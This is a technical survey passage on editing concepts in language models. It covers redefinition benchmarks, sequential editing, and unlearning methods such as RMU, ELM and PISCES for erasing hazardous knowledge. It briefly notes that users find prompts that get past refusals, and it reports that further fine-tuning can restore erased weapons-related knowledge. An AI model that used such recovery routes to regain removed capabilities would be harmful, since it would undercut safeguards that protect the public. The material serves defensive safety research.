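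They added two measures to the usual ones. Instance Change uses a yes-or-no question, such as "Whether Victoria University Press belongs to category publisher?", which the model answers before and after the edit. With $I = 1$ for yes and $I = 0$ for no,

$$\text{Instance Change} = I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}}$$

An answer scores 1 if it changes from yes to no, 0 if it stays the same, and −1 if it changes from no to yes. The published figure is the average score as a percentage. Two examples with answers precede each question. One of them classes FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, as a publisher, so the prompt works against the edit when the edited concept is "publisher".

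The Concept Consistency metric evaluates the definition that the edited model writes freely. GPT-4 scores this text 1 if it is closer to the new definition, −1 if it is closer to the old one and 0 if it resembles neither. A graduate student also scored 50 of the texts and agreed with GPT-4 on 47.

This second measure is necessary because edit success checks a definition one token at a time and always supplies the correct preceding words. Definitions in the dataset average 13 tokens, and when a model writes the whole definition itself, one early error can lead it to write something unrelated. After an edit meant to redefine a type of prison camp as a minor planet, the model described a film from 1945. Another edit was meant to redefine a beach volleyball player as a candidate for an award or position, but the model wrote about somebody with "the potential to participate in the sport of beach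 volleyball". Wang and colleagues count this as keeping the original meaning, although it reads more like a blend of the two definitions.

### New definitions with the old instances

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The first three columns of figures are for swaps within a superclass. The figures for swaps between superclasses were almost the same.

| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change, same superclass | Instance Change, different superclass |
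|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 90% | 85% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 92% | 71% | 93% | 33% | 35% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 78% | 90% | 31% | 36% |
| In-context editing | 89% | 87% | 77% | 4% | 2% |

Fine-tuning was the best way to install a new definition. When the fine-tuned model wrote freely, 366 of its definitions were closer to the new definition and only 71 were closer to the original. But the model hardly ever reclassified an instance. All the Instance Change figures correspond to whole numbers out of 452, which suggests that the test used one instance per concept. If so, fine-tuning changed the classification of three instances in one version and two in the other.

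Its high generalization score is consistent with this, because all 20 rephrased prompts ask for a definition, in wordings such as "When we talk about publisher, we mean". A model can do well on them by learning what to write when asked to define the word, without using the word differently elsewhere.

The split between fine-tuning and ROME is less clear on other models. On GPT-J, fine-tuning moved 19% to 22% of instances and ROME only 13% to 14%. On Mistral-7B, fine-tuning moved none, ROME about 11% and MEMIT about 16%. In-context editing scored −18% on GPT-J because the model had rejected some instances before the edit and accepted them afterwards. Wang and colleagues had tried to choose instances that each model already recognized, but GPT-J evidently didn't recognize all of them.

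A concept's position in the tree made little difference. Measured by Concept Consistency, some methods did slightly better on concepts at the ends of branches than on those in the middle, and swaps within a superclass were easier than swaps between superclasses. *KnowledgeSmith*, which used its own hierarchies, found a larger difference between levels with MEND. In biology, with a training set of 1,000, editing accuracy was 46% at the lowest level, 39% at the root and 35% in between. With 10,000, accuracy was still about 40% at the lowest level but fell to around 20% at the other two. Edits at the root spread down the tree more strongly than corrections at the bottom spread up it.

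### Inheritance or disruption

The Instance Change score doesn't distinguish between two reasons a model's answer may change from yes to no. The model may apply the new definition of "publisher" and answer no because Victoria University Press isn't a very tall building, which would be inheritance. Or the edit may have damaged the model's representation of the word so badly that the model no longer connects it with anything, which would be disruption. About a third of the instances left their old category when ROME edited LLaMA-2, which could reflect partial success or damage.

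Disruption is a real possibility because the test question contains the word "publisher". ROME stores the new definition under the key for that word, so the edit affects the question directly, regardless of what the model has learned about the press. The model's completion of a prompt without the word, such as "Victoria University Press is a type of", might not change at all.

One could separate the two explanations by asking the model about things that fit the new definition. If "publisher" now means a very tall building, it should answer yes when asked whether the Burj Khalifa is a publisher. Instance Change measures only whether instances of the old definition leave the concept, not whether new ones enter it.

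Research on fact edits gives some reason to suspect disruption. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested edited models with questions about the same subject but a different relation. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a question might ask where Microsoft has its headquarters. Models edited with MEMIT preferred the new answer (here, "Steve Jobs") to the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, and models edited with ROME did so in 51% to 67%. Ye and colleagues explain that an edit meant as "change this fact about the subject" can also work as "give this answer whenever the subject appears". The experiment didn't include definitions, but if redefinitions behave the same way, the model may tend to say "very tall building" whenever "publisher" appears. That would lower the probability of a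 yes without any reasoning about the press.

### Many redefinitions in a row

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, applied redefinitions one after another without restoring the model. They wanted to know why a long series of edits damages a model, and they blame the condition number of the edited weight matrix:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

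A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. Its condition number, $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, is the ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest. As edits accumulated, $\sigma_{\max}$ grew and $\sigma_{\min}$ hardly changed, so $\kappa$ rose. The team proved that the worst-case disturbance to a stored key-value pair rises with $\kappa$, so the 201st edit can do much more harm than the first.

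Their remedy, PRUNE, adds up all the weight changes and compresses any stretching factor $\hat\sigma$ in the total that exceeds the largest factor of the original matrix:

$$F(\hat\sigma) = \log_{\alpha}\hat\sigma - \log_{\alpha}\sigma_{\max} + \sigma_{\max}$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the original matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the compression. A singular value equal to $\sigma_{\max}$ stays the same, and larger ones grow only logarithmically. The table shows the results of editing LLaMA-2 7B with ROME on ConceptEdit, with and without PRUNE.

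| Edits so far | Edit success, ROME | Instance Change, ROME | Edit success, ROME with PRUNE | Instance Change, ROME with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 25% | 76% | 25% |
| 50 | 55% | 12% | 57% | 8% |
| 100 | 28% | 10% | 46% | 20% |
| 200 | 10% | −9% | 36% | 32% |

Without PRUNE, the model had lost most of its new definitions after 200 edits and scored zero on a test of arithmetic word problems. It deteriorated faster than it did under the same number of fact edits. Ma and colleagues take the low Instance Change scores to mean that ROME mainly changes the definition and leaves the instances in the same category.

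The results with PRUNE could reflect disruption rather than redefinition. Between 50 and 200 edits, the share of definitions that the model retained fell from 57% to 36%, while Instance Change rose from 8% to 32%. If instances moved because the model was applying the new definitions, Instance Change should have fallen too. Its rise suggests that something else was moving them. However, the samples are small, and the scores vary so irregularly that the trend could be chance. The −9% without PRUNE is also hard to attribute to redefinition, because it means that more answers changed from no to yes than from yes to no.

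Newer methods are much better at keeping definitions in place. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, multiply the weight matrix by a rotation instead of adding something to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = RW, \qquad R^{\top}R = I$$

A rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect) changes the direction of a vector but not its length, so every stretching factor of $W$ remains the same and the condition number can't grow. The method, MOSE, chooses the $R$ that minimizes

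$$\lambda\,\lVert RWK_0 - WK_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert RWK_1 - V_1 \rVert^2$$

where $K_0$ holds the keys to protect, $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on old knowledge. This is MEMIT's trade-off with the extra condition that the change must be a rotation.

After 4,000 sequential redefinitions of concepts in Llama-3-8B, MOSE's edit success was 97% for swaps within a superclass and 79% for swaps between superclasses. AlphaEdit reached 81% and 70%, while ROME and MEMIT scored zero. Results on Qwen2.5-7B were similar. Definitions were still harder to retain than facts, on which MOSE scored 99%. ConceptEdit has only 452 concepts, so the 4,000 edits presumably redefined the same words several times.

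Xu and colleagues measured edit success, generalization and locality, but not Instance Change. Newer editing methods can keep far more new definitions in place than ROME or MEMIT can, but there seem to be no newer published scores for whether a concept's instances change to match its new definition.

### Tracing the concept "publisher"

Wang and colleagues applied causal tracing to the concept "publisher" in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, to find out why edits affect a concept's definition and its instances differently. They used three prompts.

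For the prompt "Victoria University Press is a type of", which represents knowledge about an instance, the MLPs mattered most around the instance's name, and attention mattered towards the end of the prompt, where the model retrieves the category. For "The definition of publisher is", both the MLPs and attention mattered around the concept's name. The last prompt was a question containing both names, about whether the instance is a type of publisher, and attention in roughly the first ten layers had a strong effect. Tracing the concept "school" gave much the same results.

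The researchers suggest that their results could be explained by the fact that ROME and MEMIT edit MLPs but not attention in the early layers. Editing MLPs may be enough to change a definition, but the link between a concept and its instances seems to depend partly on that attention.

This explanation doesn't account for the difference between the editing methods. Fine-tuning also changed only MLP weights in this experiment, and it moved almost no instances of LLaMA-2, while ROME and MEMIT moved about a third. Two concepts are also a small sample. As Hase and colleagues showed for facts, tracing is little help in predicting where an edit will work.

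A more practical response is to edit the description and the instances separately. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* does this for rules. It makes one update to the earlier layers for formulas and verbal descriptions, and another to the middle layers for concrete instances. This method edited rules substantially better than earlier methods and stayed competitive on the standard measures. If concepts need the same treatment, the editor has to supply the instances too, which loses some of the efficiency that made concept edits attractive.

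### Turning a cobra into a dog

TAXI tests properties instead of membership. It contains 976 edits to 164 subjects in 41 categories, which fall into six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. Each edit moves a subject to another category in the same group, so a cobra can become a dog. Powell and colleagues wrote the 183 properties by hand and chose categories where it would be obvious to people what should change.

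The editing method receives only the subject and its new category, as in "A cobra is a type of dog", without any properties. If the edited model then chooses "barks" for a cobra, that choice must come from what the model had already learned about dogs.

The properties of the new category divide into those that the old category lacks and those that both share. Take these shortened, invented lists:

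$$p_{\text{snake}} = \{\text{slithers, hisses, has a backbone}\}$$
$$p_{\text{dog}} = \{\text{has four legs, barks, has a backbone}\}$$

Consistency is accuracy on the properties that should change, $p_{\text{dog}} \setminus p_{\text{snake}}$, which here are having four legs and barking. Invariance is accuracy on the properties that should stay the same, $p_{\text{dog}} \cap p_{\text{snake}}$, which here is having a backbone. If the edited model chooses "barks" and "has a backbone" but picks "slithers" over "has four legs", its consistency is 1/2, its invariance is 1, and its combined score, which the paper calls property success, is 2/3.

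All the questions are multiple-choice, and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. The wrong options include the subject's old category or properties and a few random alternatives. For example, a question about the cobra's sound might offer "barks", "hisses", "moos" and "tweets".

The experiment used Llama-2 7B. For in-context editing, the prompt began with an instruction to imagine that the subject belonged to the new category.

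| Measure | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context editing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | not measured |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Invariance | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Property success | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

Random guessing would score about 0.25. The unedited model's consistency is lower because the options include the old property, which is still correct before the edit, and the model often picks it.

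After fine-tuning, the model gave the new category 98% of the time, but it did no better than chance on the properties that should have changed. The rise from 0.14 to 0.23 isn't evidence of inheritance, because a model that had lost its knowledge of cobras and started guessing would show the same rise.

ROME and in-context editing do provide such evidence, because they reached consistency scores of 0.43 and 0.47 respectively, while disruption alone would leave consistency near 0.25. Part of a category edit therefore spreads to properties that the editor never mentioned. ROME's score slightly understates this because it includes the 22% of edits in which the model didn't accept the new category. If those failures scored 0.14, like the unedited model, the successful edits would average about 0.51.

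TAXI is probably an easier test for ROME than ConceptEdit is. ROME stores "dog" under the key for "cobra", and every question about the cobra's properties contains the word "cobra", so the later layers always receive the new information. In ConceptEdit, the edit changes "publisher", but the test is about Victoria University Press, which has its own key that the edit doesn't target.

Choosing the right property doesn't show that the model reasoned from the new category. Ye and colleagues found that ROME tends to bring up the new answer wherever the edited subject appears. If this happens when cobras are reclassified as dogs, "cobra" will call up "dog", and "barks" will then look likely because it often occurs with "dog" in ordinary text. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish that association from an inference that cobras bark because they are now dogs.

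### Why high invariance flatters an editor

Every method in the table scored higher on invariance than on consistency, and Powell and colleagues conclude that the editors preserve a subject's existing properties. But a method that changed nothing would score 0.78 on invariance, the same as the unedited model. Compared with that baseline, fine-tuning and ROME did slight damage, scoring 0.73 and 0.76.

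Only in-context editing improved invariance, raising it to 0.91, the same as the human score. Its prompt names the new category, which probably helps. For example, a model that doesn't reliably answer that cobras have a backbone may do so more often once the prompt mentions dogs.

A score that combines the two kinds of property depends on how many questions there are of each kind. The published figures imply that about one property question in six concerned a shared property, so property success mostly reflects consistency. If there were equal numbers of each kind, the unedited model's property success would rise from 0.24 to 0.46 and the fine-tuned model's from 0.31 to 0.48, even though neither model would be any better at inheritance.

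### How people do on the same task

Powell and colleagues also gave the same task to 19 people in the United States, who answered 100 questions each. They had to imagine that the subject was a kind of the new category. They got 87% right, and the best participant got 95%. This confirms that people mostly agree on the answers, whereas it isn't always clear what should follow from a ConceptEdit redefinition.

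In-context editing gives the model nearly the same instruction that the participants read. Llama-2 7B had the premise in its prompt and still chose the right new property less than half the time, so its low consistency can't come from a failure to store the edit. The model reasons poorly from the premise, and stronger models may well do better. There seem to be no published TAXI results for newer models, so the gap between 0.47 and 0.86 applies to a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

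Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models would do better. Ye and colleagues applied old editing methods, including ROME, to models as recent as Qwen3.5-9B. The edited models often failed when completing a text, but they used the new facts far more successfully when answering questions in an ordinary chat. TAXI and ConceptEdit both score fixed completions, so their results may understate what an edited model can do.

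Similarity may also limit how far a category edit spreads. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) found that unedited models were more likely to extend a new property from one concept to another, such as from birds to sparrows, when the two were taxonomically related and very similar. Reclassifying a cobra as a dog adds the taxonomic relation, but a cobra still isn't much like a dog, so the edit might work better with a Siamese cat. TAXI's published breakdown doesn't settle this, because it reports similar consistency across the six groups but doesn't compare moves between similar categories with moves between dissimilar ones.

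The subject's familiarity made only a small difference. ROME scored 0.45 for unusual subjects, such as the Pekingese, and 0.40 for typical ones, such as the Labrador. The names of the typical subjects appear about ten times as often in a large collection of training text, so the model presumably has more associations with them that an edit must override.

TAXI only moves things at the bottom of a hierarchy. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024) also makes edits one level up, to test whether more abstract facts are harder to edit. Its 198 edits come from 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal, where one edit turns the British Shorthair into a dog and the other turns cats in general into plants. The second edit ought to have a wider effect than any in TAXI, because every breed of cat should then become a plant too.

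### Correcting common sense

Commonsense knowledge, like knowledge about categories, concerns kinds of things, such as soil or furniture, rather than named individuals. It is awkward to edit because a question can have many right answers. An apple, for example, can be green, red or yellow. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, avoided this problem by having the model judge whole statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil", as true or false.

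They used GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, which were already old models at the time. Without training on the task, GPT-2 XL's accuracy was about 51%, barely above chance, and causal tracing showed no pattern. They therefore trained the models on the task first, which raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy to between 74% and 77%, and then edited the models to correct the remaining mistakes. In the trained models, causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the early layers.

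A modified version of MEMIT can edit at the last token of the subject, verb or object, while the original always uses the subject. It also searches over more groups of layers. On the PEP3k test statements, edits at the verb corrected 88% of GPT-2 XL's mistakes and made 7% of its right answers wrong. They raised the F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, from 76% to 92%, while further fine-tuning instead of editing reached 81% at best. On another test set, 20Q, edits at the object worked best and raised F1 from 76% to 88%.

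The team then checked how far the corrections spread. For each mistake in a sample, GPT-3 wrote statements that should change with the correction, statements that should not, and two steps of reasoning supporting the right answer. For example, the model should reject "Furnishings make noise", and the supporting steps are "Furnishings are inanimate objects" and "Inanimate objects cannot make noise".

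On PEP3k, edits at the verb raised accuracy from 23% to 71% on statements with a synonym for the object, but only from 34% to 37% on paraphrases of the whole statement. Accuracy on the supporting reasons stayed at 31%. The edits also changed about 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues describe the improvements as balanced across the measures, which is fair compared with fine-tuning but doesn't account for the lack of improvement on reasons.

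Longer fine-tuning raised accuracy to 62% on reasons and 69% on paraphrases, but it preserved only 26% of the answers that should not have changed, and F1 on the test statements fell to 57%. The higher accuracy on reasons may not reflect better reasoning, because every supporting reason is a true statement, and a model that had become more likely to answer "true" would also score higher on them.

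It is also debatable whether the reasons ought to change. If furniture is inanimate and inanimate objects are silent, then furniture is silent, but the fact that furniture is silent doesn't imply either premise. Somebody could accept that fact without settling on a reason for it. The properties in TAXI are different, because four legs and barking belong to the category that the edit assigns to the cobra. A model that still gives the cobra a snake's body hasn't incorporated what the edit means.

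## Removing a concept

Unlike redefining a concept, erasing one doesn't teach the model a new answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold that a model should no longer produce correct information about the Harry Potter books after that concept is erased, but should keep its other knowledge and abilities.

An erasure method works from a sample of text but must also remove facts that the sample leaves out. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) requires this by withholding the test questions from the method.

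People want to remove knowledge from a model when it is private, under copyright or unnecessary for the model's purpose, such as knowledge of guns in a chatbot for children. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. Safety researchers therefore want to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, so that these prompts produce nothing useful.

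### What an erasure has to pass

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for removing a concept, and other researchers use much the same requirements under different names.

- Innocence means that the knowledge is gone. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the model should score about 25%, which is what guessing would give.
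- Specificity means that other knowledge stays. Most studies check this with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ask about neighbouring subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after the erasure of Harry Potter.
- Seamlessness means that the model still writes fluently, even when the prompt mentions the erased subject.
- Robustness means that the knowledge doesn't return under hostile prompts or after further training.

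A method has to meet all of these criteria at once, because a ruined model easily meets the first. When Gandikota and colleagues removed the part of their method that protects other knowledge, the model scored 24% on biosecurity questions, as desired, but also 24% on MMLU.

The standard test for dangerous knowledge is Li and colleagues' WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing questions about actual weapons would have been hazardous, so experts wrote questions about precursors, components and neighbouring topics. They also withheld 122 biosecurity questions they considered too sensitive. Models did about equally well on the public and withheld questions, before and after erasure, which suggests the public questions are a fair substitute. A high score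 doesn't prove a model is dangerous, though, since the model may know the separate facts without being able to put them together.

### RMU: disrupting the activations

Li and colleagues' own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model until dangerous text produces useless activations. It begins by drawing a random vector $u$ of length one, which stays fixed throughout. Let $h_{\text{old}}(t)$ be the original model's activation vector for token $t$ at a chosen layer, and $h_{\text{new}}(t)$ the vector in the model under training. The loss has two parts, each averaged over the tokens of its own set of texts:

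$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first part of the loss pushes every activation on dangerous text towards the same long, meaningless vector $c\,u$, while the second part keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. The number $c$ sets the vector's length, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to ordinary text. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers are bad at processing unusually long vectors from earlier ones. Training changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

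The dangerous texts were biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. RMU worked less well when harmless biology papers were used as the ordinary text, because training on text so close to the target tended to restore the erased knowledge.

| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64% → 31% | 44% → 28% | 58% → 57% |
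| Yi-34B | 75% → 31% | 50% → 29% | 73% → 71% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75% → 34% | 52% → 31% | 68% → 67% |

Three earlier methods did far worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that lowered biosecurity accuracy the most still left it at 44%, and it cut the model's conversation score from 7.3 to 1.4 out of 10.

The overall MMLU score doesn't show damage to knowledge close to the target. RMU preserved accuracy on college biology and computer science but sharply reduced it on virology and computer security, even though those questions are introductory. The Wikipedia text RMU uses doesn't indicate which parts of virology to keep. RippleBench measures this kind of damage topic by topic.

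It is less certain that RMU removes anything. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* shows mathematically that pushing activations towards a random vector lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that enters the computation whenever the model detects a dangerous context. On that account, the model has learned to disrupt its own answers and may still contain the facts. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random push treats all features of the text alike, so it can't spare knowledge that dangerous and harmless subjects share.

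### ELM: writing like a novice

RMU specifies what the activations should look like but not what the model should write. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method by Gandikota and colleagues, trains the model to write about the erased subject as it predicts a novice would.

They place one of two descriptions before a passage. The first, $c_-$, presents the writer as an expert on the subject, and the second, $c_+$, as someone with no knowledge of it. The original model then gives each possible next token $x$ a probability under each description. ELM's target combines these with the ordinary probability:

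$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid c_+)}{P(x \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction is proportional to the model's implied odds that a novice, rather than an expert, wrote the token. The model therefore acts as its own classifier, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose only two tokens are possible, a correct technical term and a vague word, and the model normally gives each 50%. As an expert it would give the term 80%, and as a novice 20%. With $\eta = 1$, the term's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.125$ and the vague word's becomes $0.5 \times 0.8/0.2 = 2$. After rescaling, the term has a probability of about 6%.

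Training then moves the model's predictions towards this target on text about the subject and keeps them close to the original predictions on other text. For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues add a third loss term that trains the model on passages sampled from the target, because otherwise the model writes gibberish when the subject comes up. Training changes only low-rank adapters in the early layers. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. This resembles a rank-one edit, but it has a slightly higher rank and is learned through training rather than calculated with a formula.

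In the table, perplexity measures how unpredictable the edited model's text about the erased subject is to a separate model. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean more fluent text.

| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
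| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% | 3.2 |
| | ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% | 4.8 |

ELM also lowered the biosecurity score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 34%. The third training term was unnecessary for the two largest models, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to these models' better internal representation of what an expert would write. If they are right, the method should get easier to apply as models improve.

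The claim that ELM's text is more fluent than RMU's holds for Zephyr but not for the Llama model. Perplexity is also a poor measure of fluency, because repetition is easy to predict. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced two of ELM's training targets with random ones, the model answered a question about viruses by repeating "crefactor" followed by a number. That version still scored 9.5 on perplexity, better than the full method's 11.0. The full method's answer to the same question began "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant", which is English but barely answers the question. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes makes little sense and that the edit somewhat damages the model's knowledge of nearby subjects.

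The result was weaker for fiction. ELM lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on Harry Potter questions from 66% to 38%, which is well above guessing. An earlier method designed around Harry Potter lowered it only to 59%.

### PISCES: taking the concept out of the weights

RMU and ELM both train the model on examples, and the training determines which weights change. PISCES, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, locates the concept in the weights and edits it there. It works on the value vectors of the MLP layers, which each layer adds together to form its output. A single value vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting it would remove more than the target concept.

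1. A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of features for each layer. The autoencoder learned them from the layer's outputs, but because those outputs are sums of value vectors, the same features can describe the value vectors too.
2. For each feature, the method checks which tokens it makes more or less likely. If these tokens are mostly names and terms from Harry Potter, the feature is a candidate. A person makes the final selection.
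3. The method breaks every value vector into features and picks those that contain a lot of a chosen feature $f$. The strength $m_f$ of the feature in the vector must reach a fraction $\tau$ of its maximum $\hat m_f$ over all value vectors in the layer.
4. In the vectors it has picked, it replaces the strength of the feature with a negative number, $-\mu\,\hat m_f$, so that the vector now pushes the model away from the concept.
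5. It turns the features back into a vector and writes that vector into the model in place of the old one.

Each reconstruction introduces a small error, which is why the method edits only some of the vectors. The number $\tau$ controls how many.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models, one at a time, and tried 100 settings of every method. The models answered questions about each concept in their own words, and another model judged the answers. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's score.

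| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16% | 38% | 57% |
| | ELM | 15% | 54% | 89% |
| | RMU | 22% | 77% | 92% |
| | PISCES | 14% | 84% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 25% | 59% | 93% |
| | ELM | 21% | 71% | 98% |
| | RMU | 8% | 87% | 99% |
| | PISCES | 8% | 88% | 99% |

Editing the facts one by one with MEMIT did the most damage to similar subjects on both models. PISCES did best on Gemma, but RMU matched it on Llama within the margin of error. RMU looks much better here than it did on Gandikota and colleagues' Llama model. The two studies differ in their concepts, questions and amount of tuning, so a ranking of these methods from any single study deserves some caution.

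PISCES depends on the autoencoder having found the right features. It worked best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, where the features were clear, and less well on uranium. Across the concepts, better-matched features correlated with lower accuracy after the edit (−0.72). Training the autoencoders takes considerable computation, but once they exist the method needs very little, and erasing ten concepts takes about as much as erasing one.

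### Removal or suppression

A model that fails every question about a subject may still have the knowledge in its weights. To test for this, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, search the weights of two open models for concept vectors, which are individual vectors that each promote the vocabulary of one concrete concept. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, contains hundreds of such concepts. They apply existing erasure methods and measure how much the vectors change.

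The methods barely changed the concept vectors and mostly just stopped the model from using them. When Hong and colleagues destroyed the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to hostile prompts, which is good evidence that the vectors carried at least part of that knowledge. The benchmark can't detect knowledge spread over many vectors, so it may miss some of what a method removes or leaves behind.

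Li and colleagues concluded the opposite about RMU, that it does more than hide the information. They trained linear probes to read the right answers from the edited model's activations at every layer, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But RMU scrambles the activations that the probes read. Its training doesn't change the weights of any layer after the chosen one, so any facts stored in those weights are still there, and the probes fail because the scrambled input no longer retrieves them.

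### Whether the knowledge comes back

If the knowledge is still in the weights, further training may make it usable again. The earliest evidence for this comes from small models that label the names in a text. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted the half of these models' neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the deletion cut the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.03. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.92. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had responded to a similar concept before and now responded to both.

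This result shows how fast a damaged network can relearn a concept, but not that any knowledge survived the deletion, because the retraining repeated the original task. The deletion was also crude. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more harm than deleting the same number of neurons for place names.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a more telling test. They trained the edited models further on the erased subject but left out the answers to the test questions, so any answers the models recovered must have come from what was still in them. On Llama-3.1-8B, ELM's accuracy rose from 21% of the original level to 103%, RMU's from 8% to 93%, and PISCES's from 8% to 65%. On Gemma, PISCES rose from 14% to 52%. MEMIT also ended at 52% on Gemma, but it had damaged so much else in that model that the low figure doesn't count in its favor.

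Training can restore erased knowledge even if it doesn't concern the erased subject. Barez and colleagues cite two studies in which a small amount of harmless, unrelated training restored dangerous knowledge. In the LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, training on unrelated material raised accuracy on the multiple-choice WMDP test for five of six erasure methods. However, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine when the researchers read them, and the rest had contradictory reasoning or broken text. Multiple-choice scores can therefore exaggerate how much knowledge returns. This matters less for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' figures, which come from open-ended answers.

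How serious this is depends on who can train the model. Anyone can train a model whose weights are public. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to let customers train the model or, as Li and colleagues propose, let them train it and then erase the dangerous knowledge again before they use it.

### Editing the embeddings as well

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suggest that erased knowledge returns so easily partly because erasure methods that edit the MLP layers leave the embedding matrix unchanged. This matrix is the table where a model looks up a starting vector for each token before the first layer. The vectors for "Hogwarts" and "wand" carry some information about Harry Potter, which remains after the edit.

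Their remedy, EMBER, takes the embeddings of tokens from two sets of texts, one about the concept and one neutral, and approximates them as combinations of shared directions. Each direction $z_i$ belongs to a small group of tokens, and $Y_{i,t}$ records how much of it token $t$ contains. The method selects the set $F$ of directions that occur mainly in tokens from the texts about the concept, has another model confirm the match, and subtracts them from the embedding $e_t$:

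$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ removes exactly the estimated share of the concept, and larger values often work better. EMBER supplements other methods. Suslik and colleagues combined it with RMU; with CRISP, which fine-tunes the model to suppress autoencoder features; and with SNMF, which removes directions from the MLP weights. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions for 18 concepts, where guessing would score 25%.

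| Method | Erased concept | Erased concept after further training | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | | 92% |
| RMU | 23% | 70% | 78% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% | 82% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% | 77% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% | 79% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% | 76% |

After correcting for guessing, the model regained about three-quarters of its original knowledge after RMU alone, 37% after RMU with EMBER, and 17% after SNMF with EMBER. EMBER helped less on Gemma, where it reduced the knowledge regained from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. Adding noise of a similar size to the same embeddings did little, so the improvement comes from the choice of directions.

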